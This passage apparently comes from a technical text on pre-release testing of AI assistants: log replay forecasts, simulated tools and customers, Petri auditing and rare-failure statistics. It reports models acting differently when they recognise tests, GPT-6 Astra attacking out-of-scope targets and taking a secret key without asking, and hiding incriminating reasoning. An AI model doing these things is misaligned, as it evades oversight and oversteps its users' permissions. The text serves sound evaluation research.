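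Suppose the shop wants to replace the model behind its assistant. It picks 10,000 customer messages at random from last month's chats and has the new model answer each one, with the earlier part of the conversation as context. If 12 of the answers promise a refund that breaks the rules, the shop can expect roughly 12 in every 10,000 to do so after the switch. No customer sees these answers, so the shop pays only for the computing time.

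This is operational testing that uses last month's chats to approximate the operational profile. The approximation is imperfect because each conversation still contains the old model's earlier answers. If the new assistant had begun by asking for an order number, the customer's later messages would have been different. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what customers would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

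### Forecasts and outcomes

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

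They compared the simulation with OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, which are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. These cover nine of the content categories. Among the cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the prompts could never indicate a change. Without that category, the simulation's lead is much smaller, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts.

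Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because any forecast that puts the rate of fabricated facts well above the rate of extremism will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

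The team's main registered test also compared the simulation with reusing the last model's rates, and the simulation did not do better overall (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
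| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where false statements about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It did worst in the last row, on *calculator hacking*, in which the model does a sum with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

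OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the old rate is a good forecast when little changes. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, but a simulation can sometimes predict a change, which the old rate never can.

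After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they had registered. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting the mistakes raised the main result's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. It also weakened the evidence for the simulation's advantage over challenging prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and they say readers shouldn't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

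The audit in step 3 has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. However, that audit was done in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misbehaviour. The team concludes that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

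### Errors from the prompts and errors from the environment

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then replayed its real conversations in the simulated setting with the same model. Since the model and messages were unchanged, any large difference in the rates had to come from the setting. To measure the effect of the messages, the team compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users.

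The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will write. The two errors can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

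Rates can change even while the model stays the same. For the median category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, but it suggests using the most recent conversations available. If the shop replays its July chats to forecast December, it will see too few questions about late presents.

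### Inputs that a model can recognise as tests

The team also measured evaluation awareness by showing complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

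A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, in 62% and 76% of those runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

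Good behaviour on a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour in deployment. An assistant that always refuses improper refunds would pass, but so would one that refuses them only when the conversation looks like a test. Running more recognisable tests can't distinguish the two.

Suppose a model recognises 990 of 1,000 test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other ten are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it misbehaves in a fifth of ordinary conversations, it has about an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8^10) and so scoring 1,000 out of 1,000.

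A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it would in real use, if it takes risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes simulated hacking exercises in which AISI made it seem that internet access had been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI says the result would be notably weaker evidence about real use if the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation.

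The safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Simulating the tools

A tester can regenerate a chat reply with little more than the conversation and the model. But an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation, and testers can seldom restore all of them to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. If the shop replayed its chats with the real refund tool connected, it would pay some customers twice.

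Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the tool simulator:

- the original run, so that it could answer an identical call with the identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, in a closed environment where it could run commands
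- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same run, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still find differences. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which may be when it does something its developers didn't expect.

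OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol as ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This gap is too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though Astra had fewer flags overall.

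The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time. A judge based on Sol chose the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time, though the earlier test used a different judge. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the difference, but the exclusion can't remove cases where a model noticed the test without writing it down. OpenAI also warns that its employees use Codex differently from its customers, so the results better reflect internal use.

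### Public conversations in place of private logs

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and its creators offered people free use of ChatGPT if they agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

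Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but it's a poor guide to whether a new model is slightly better or worse than the last.

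Outsiders also can't usually read a commercial model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for the categories that rely on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that WildChat works equally well for other companies' models, and old chats provide little evidence about agents that edit files or spend money.

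### Simulated customers

A business can also have a language model play its customers. Unlike a replay, this produces complete conversations in which each simulated customer reacts to what the new assistant writes. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method at Nubank, a bank whose assistant helps customers in Brazil with card delivery. The simulator invents customers with different problems and writing styles, and makes up results for the assistant's tool calls.

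They checked the simulator against four versions of the assistant that had already served real customers, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. Another model scored every conversation on five kinds of failure. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that high about one time in eight.

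The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent a median of six messages instead of three. Nearly a quarter of the real customers sent only one message. The difference in length matters for testing because an assistant that handles a full explanation well may do badly with "card not here". Domain experts who read conversations without knowing their source correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

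Even so, the simulator helped the team decide what to try next. They used it to develop a new assistant, which they then tested on real customers. The share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a satisfaction score rose by 36.69 points. The new assistant also handled more kinds of request than the old one, so the gains can't all be attributed to the simulator. In another round, they simulated over 16,000 conversations to compare 29 configurations, far more than they could reasonably have tried on customers.

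The simulation stops at the *tool boundary*, the point where the assistant calls a tool. The team replaced tools that could change anything with made-up ones, so the tests didn't cover the bank's own software, its delays or lasting changes to its records. A shop that did the same would learn whether its assistant calls the refund tool at the right time. But if the order software paid a second refund after someone reopened an order, the tests would miss the fault because the made-up tool would report success. The shop would have to test or analyse the order software itself to find it.

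### Auditing agents

Logs contain only situations that have already arisen. If no employee has ever asked the shop's assistant to hide a mistake from an accountant, replaying old chats won't show how it would respond. An *auditing agent* can invent such situations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a tester writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model plays out the scenario with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

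Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to make the scenarios more realistic. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and flags any that look implausible for rewriting. The team also added details to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. That figure counts only cases where the model mentioned a test. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of it.

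Some clues that a scenario is a test are easier to remove than others. Testers can avoid inconsistent tool responses, but a scenario about unusual power or secret information may look like a test because of its subject, and removing the subject would mean testing something else. Some models failed to detect the temptation when it was made less obvious, so a tester might record good behaviour when the model did not detect the chance to misbehave.

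The latest version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on called Dish that runs the model inside the software of a real coding agent. According to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that has taken over Petri's development, the model sees the same system prompt and tool definitions as in real use, while the auditor plays the human user. When Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code in an experiment with five scenarios, the share of audits that a judge found more realistic than a real coding session rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In extreme or implausible scenarios, the task itself was then what looked most artificial.

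Petri's scores are detection rates, useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. They don't measure how often a model misbehaves in use. Anthropic points out that they depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If the shop's auditor finds that the assistant hides mistakes, the shop can write a grader for that behaviour and replay its chats to estimate how common it is.

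### Conversations missing from the logs

Williams and colleagues' main forecasts exclude business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, everything sent through the programming interface, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the shop's assistant calls an OpenAI model through the programming interface, those forecasts don't cover its customers, so the shop has to replay its own chats to learn how a new model will respond to them.

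Testers also can't use old conversations to test new abilities. If the new assistant can change a delivery address but the old one couldn't, the logs will contain few requests for this and no examples of what customers write after a change succeeds. A new model may attract new kinds of users too. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models, and so are not evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in capability.

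A replay has the same weakness as any fixed list of old attacks. It can show that last month's fake management notices fail against the new assistant, but not how long a fraudster would need to write one that succeeds. The sample is also likely to miss failures that ordinary users very rarely cause. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

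The forecasts also depend on the graders. Using the same ones before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a grader that can't recognise a failure will miss it both times. The forecast will then look accurate even if the failure is common. Some graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts.

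The company whose model is being tested owns the best data. It also chooses which conversations to sample, writes the graders and measures the outcome. Registering forecasts in advance, as Williams and colleagues did, makes it harder to hide a bad forecast, but readers know about the factor of 21 only because the team published it. Outsiders still can't repeat the measurement because the conversations are private.

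## How much testing a rare failure needs

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulated deployments to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A popular assistant can answer far more messages than that in a day, so rarer failures can still happen daily. Finding no failures in testing still puts an upper limit on how common they can be, and running more tests lowers that limit.

### The rule of three

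If the assistant fails in each conversation with probability θ, and the n test conversations are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − θ)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so θ ≈ 3/n. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6.

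If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Testers can apply the rule knowing only the number of tests, but to use the discovery estimate from fuzzing they need a record of what each test reached.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time for the shop to have that many conversations |
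| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

If an assistant fails once in 10 million conversations, a million tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Over a billion conversations with customers, the assistant will fail about 100 times. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 30 million tests without a failure. An assistant whose true rate is just under that limit would average about three failures in those tests, so it will almost certainly not pass. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

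Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that safety reports often give a count of zero as though it were a rate. In one of their examples, an evaluation of an OpenAI model found no cases of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 930. Two counts of zero also can't show which of two models is safer. In an experiment on security code, a model and a version fine-tuned to write safer code both typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the fine-tuned version failed less often.

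The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, point out that thousands of tests need an automated checker, which will probably miss some failures. They also say that testing has to restart from zero after every fix, because nobody can be confident that the fix worked. A shop that updates its assistant every month will therefore never collect eight years of clean conversations with one version.

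### Why testing can't show very high reliability

In 1993 two papers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of the most critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered systems that may fail no more than once in 10 million to a billion hours. Testing for the stricter target requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

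They also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how quickly failures became rarer during debugging, but they still need far too much testing. Engineers can also run several separately written programs side by side and hope that they don't all fail together. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But independence is an assumption, and checking it at such low rates takes as much testing as before.

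*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes achieving very high reliability from demonstrating it. A program may fail only once in a billion hours, but a regulator who must approve it before its first flight can't learn that from tests.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, and a major software update could force the test to start again.

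Later replies mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute its implications. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who do only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk. The number of tests needed depends on the target failure rate. If an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough, and a team can run them in a reasonable time.

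A tester can also use evidence from outside the tests. Suppose engineers have carefully checked the code for the shop's refund limit and believe there is a 50% chance that it has no faults, in which case it will never fail, however many refunds it handles. If it does have a fault, they expect it to fail at least one test in 1,000. Faulty code would then have less than a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000 tests in a row, so if the code passes them all, the probability that it is faultless rises from 50% to over 99%.

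Bertolino and Strigini analyse this kind of reasoning and warn against applying it to complex programs that almost certainly contain faults. It's reasonable for a few lines of payment code, but nobody has good reason to think a language model never gives a bad answer.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, look for cautious conclusions that can be drawn from an expert's uncertain judgement. For example, an expert may be 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next use is just over 1%, about 100 times the expert's figure of 1 in 10,000. A few clean tests would rule out a system that always fails, so judgement and testing together can support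 a stronger claim than either can alone.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

The rule of three treats every clean test as the same, although some prompts come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability p and convert it into a score:

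ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher p gives a higher score, and the scores can take any value from minus to plus infinity, which makes it possible to fit a straight line to them. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

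Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The worst score should rise by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In practice, the tester fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts is likely to score about −1.5 and the worst of 1,000 about −1.0:

| Number of prompts | Worst score | Its elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.011 |
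| 1,000 | −1.0 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 0.37 |

A shop that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once might well see no failures. It would still learn from the forecast that a set of 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues' paper prints the method's formula with the wrong sign in front of b. In this example, a is about −4.6 and b is about −11.5, so the printed version would give the worst of 100,000 prompts a score of 5, or a 99% chance of failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

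The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. For many distributions, the largest value follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this form. Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect the same pattern here, but they have not proved that it holds for a given model.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the main experiments, p was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run to calculate. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions, all now several generations old.

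Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

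Some of the forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been wrong by a factor of ten, the others would have to be wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000 to produce that average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

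Later tests have had mixed results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 30% of a set of harmful requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy. The second group was only about twice as large as the first, and both groups contained versions of nearly every request, because the full set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests.

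Schwarzer and Niekum got worse results with real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most serious error happens when the deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks written by an optimiser. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes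 only the milder prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecasts become accurate. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60. The training needs safeguards, because it can improve the forecasts partly by making the model less safe. In a version without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

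### Testing rare cases more often than they occur

*Importance sampling* makes failures common during the test and then corrects the result. Suppose one in 100,000 of the shop's conversations involves an order with two vouchers, and the assistant mishandles a fifth of these. That is two failures per million conversations, so a tester who draws ordinary conversations will need 500,000 on average to see one failure.

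Instead, the tester can run 1,000 conversations and include two vouchers in half of them. About 100 will fail. In real use, the share of conversations with two vouchers is 0.00001, not the 0.5 used in the test, so each failure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, or two in a million, which is correct.

In general, if input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

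The estimate covers only failures in the places the tester knew to look. If the other 500 conversations in the example all go well, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% among ordinary orders, which is 3,000 times the estimate for vouchers. The shop could easily quote the two-in-a-million estimate and leave out the higher limit.

Weights can also become very large. If an input is a million times as likely in real use as in the test, a single failure on it will dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs are prone to failure and limits the weights in a standard way, by mixing in some ordinary inputs. If a tenth of the tests come from the real distribution, no weight can exceed ten.

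### Rare answers to a single prompt

The same method works for the answers to one prompt. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations so that it gives more harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the unsteered model is to write it. An answer that only the steered model would give gets a weight close to zero. This avoids the main problem with ordinary steering tests, which is that the tester can't tell how much of the bad behaviour a prompt could also produce. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

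Their results also show how little one answer per prompt reveals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Grading mistakes could account for some of that increase. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of prompts even if all 10,000 answers to each prompt were safe. Measuring very rare failures therefore takes a grader whose false alarms are much rarer than the failures.

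Rewording a request can change the failure rate by more than any sampling error in the estimate. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when a customer words the same request differently.

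In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its activations, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For some events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. However, they tested it on two fairly small models. On the smaller one, with 128 samples per estimate, the error reached a factor of about 16 in the worst 5% of repeated runs.

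Testing with an altered model can suffer from *under-coverage*, which happens when the altered model fails often but only in some of the ways the original can. A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, gives an example. The altered model calls users "numbskull" more often but is no more likely to call them "buffoon". A tester who studies its insults will underestimate how often the original model insults people, and the many insults in the sample will make the estimate look well supported.

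Reichherzer and colleagues apply the idea to models that have had safety training. They calculate how the training changed the probability of each next token, then reverse that change and continue in the same direction beyond the original model until failures become common. They then extrapolate the failure rate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 graded answers, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The tester needs full token probabilities from the model before and after the training, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

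*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model rather than an altered one. The method starts many answers and regularly shifts the sampling effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end badly. It weights the answers to keep the estimate correct, much as if each of the two copies of a duplicated answer counted for half.

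### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling still has to find some failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a tester could estimate the failure rate without finding any. They call the general problem *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model will produce a certain output, given a precise description of how inputs arise, even when that output is too rare to appear in a sample.

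A hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number, shows why this might be possible. Nobody can feasibly find a text that the standard function SHA-256 turns into a chosen 256-bit number. But it is easy to estimate the probability that a random text produces that number. It is about 2^−256, because the function's outputs behave as if they were random.

Wu and Hilton used transformers of one, two and four layers and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One method splits each activation into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently, so it can combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts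 how many of these would produce the chosen token.

The method that uses activations beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton still want more research on methods that use activations, since these might work when a search can't find any failing input. Their tests used inputs of independently drawn tokens and outputs of a single token, which is far from normal use.

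*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continued this work on similarly small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input, so it estimated their probability as zero. The paper's alternative breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of all activations reach a first level of closeness to the failure, a tenth of those reach the next, and so on for six levels, the probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Each stage starts from activations that reached the previous level, so the tester never has to wait for a one-in-a-million event.

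This method was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

### Inputs that don't arrive at random

All these calculations assume that the inputs in use come from a known distribution, usually the one the tester sampled. A fraudster breaks that assumption. The shop could run 30 million clean tests and correctly conclude that ordinary customers cause a failure less than once in 10 million conversations, but this gives no upper bound on how often someone will deliberately send the fake management notice.

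A new tool, such as the product review search, also breaks the assumption, so the clean tests from before the change no longer give a limit. Even a small change in the inputs can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on changed inputs.

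A hidden trigger may leave no trend to extrapolate. A message with three of the contractor's four tokens scores no higher than any other, so the line through the ten highest scores predicts only how ordinary messages will behave. Importance sampling over messages fails too, because the tester doesn't know which messages to draw more often.

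## Dividing a test budget between likely inputs and suspect inputs

Suppose the shop can afford 5,000 more tests of its assistant. It can replay ordinary conversations, which is operational testing, or pay a red team to attack where the shop expects trouble, which is debug testing. Frankl and colleagues compare the two with a model. They assume that developers fix every failure the tests find, and calculate how likely the repaired system is to fail in use.

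### How much failure remains after testing

Consider first a system with a single failure region, which has failure rate q and detection rate d.

One debug test misses the region with probability 1 − d, and T independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. If they all miss, the system still fails with probability q. If any test hits, a developer removes the region and the failure probability drops to zero. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore

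q × (1 − d)^T + 0 × [1 − (1 − d)^T] = q(1 − d)^T

Operational tests come from the same distribution as real use, so each one hits the region with probability q, and the result is q(1 − q)^T.

If a system has several regions that don't overlap, its failure probability is the sum of the rates of those that remain. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so with failure rates q_i and detection rates d_i we get

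- Σ q_i(1 − d_i)^T for debug testing
- Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^T for operational testing

With one region and equal numbers of tests, debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test cost different amounts, the same budget might pay for T_D debug tests or T_O operational ones. Debug testing then wins if (1 − d)^T_D is smaller than (1 − q)^T_O. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − x) ≈ −x for small x, gives

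d × T_D > q × T_O

If one red-team attempt costs as much as 50 replayed conversations, it is a better use of the budget only if it is more than 50 times as likely as a single replayed conversation to hit the target region.

### A hundred fixes that hardly help

Suppose the shop's assistant misreads day-first dates in one conversation in 1,000. The red team doesn't focus on dates, so only one in 100,000 of its tests reveals the problem. The assistant also falls for 100 different refund tricks, each needing its own fix. Ordinary customers trigger each trick by accident in one conversation in 100 million, but one red-team test in 1,000 triggers it.

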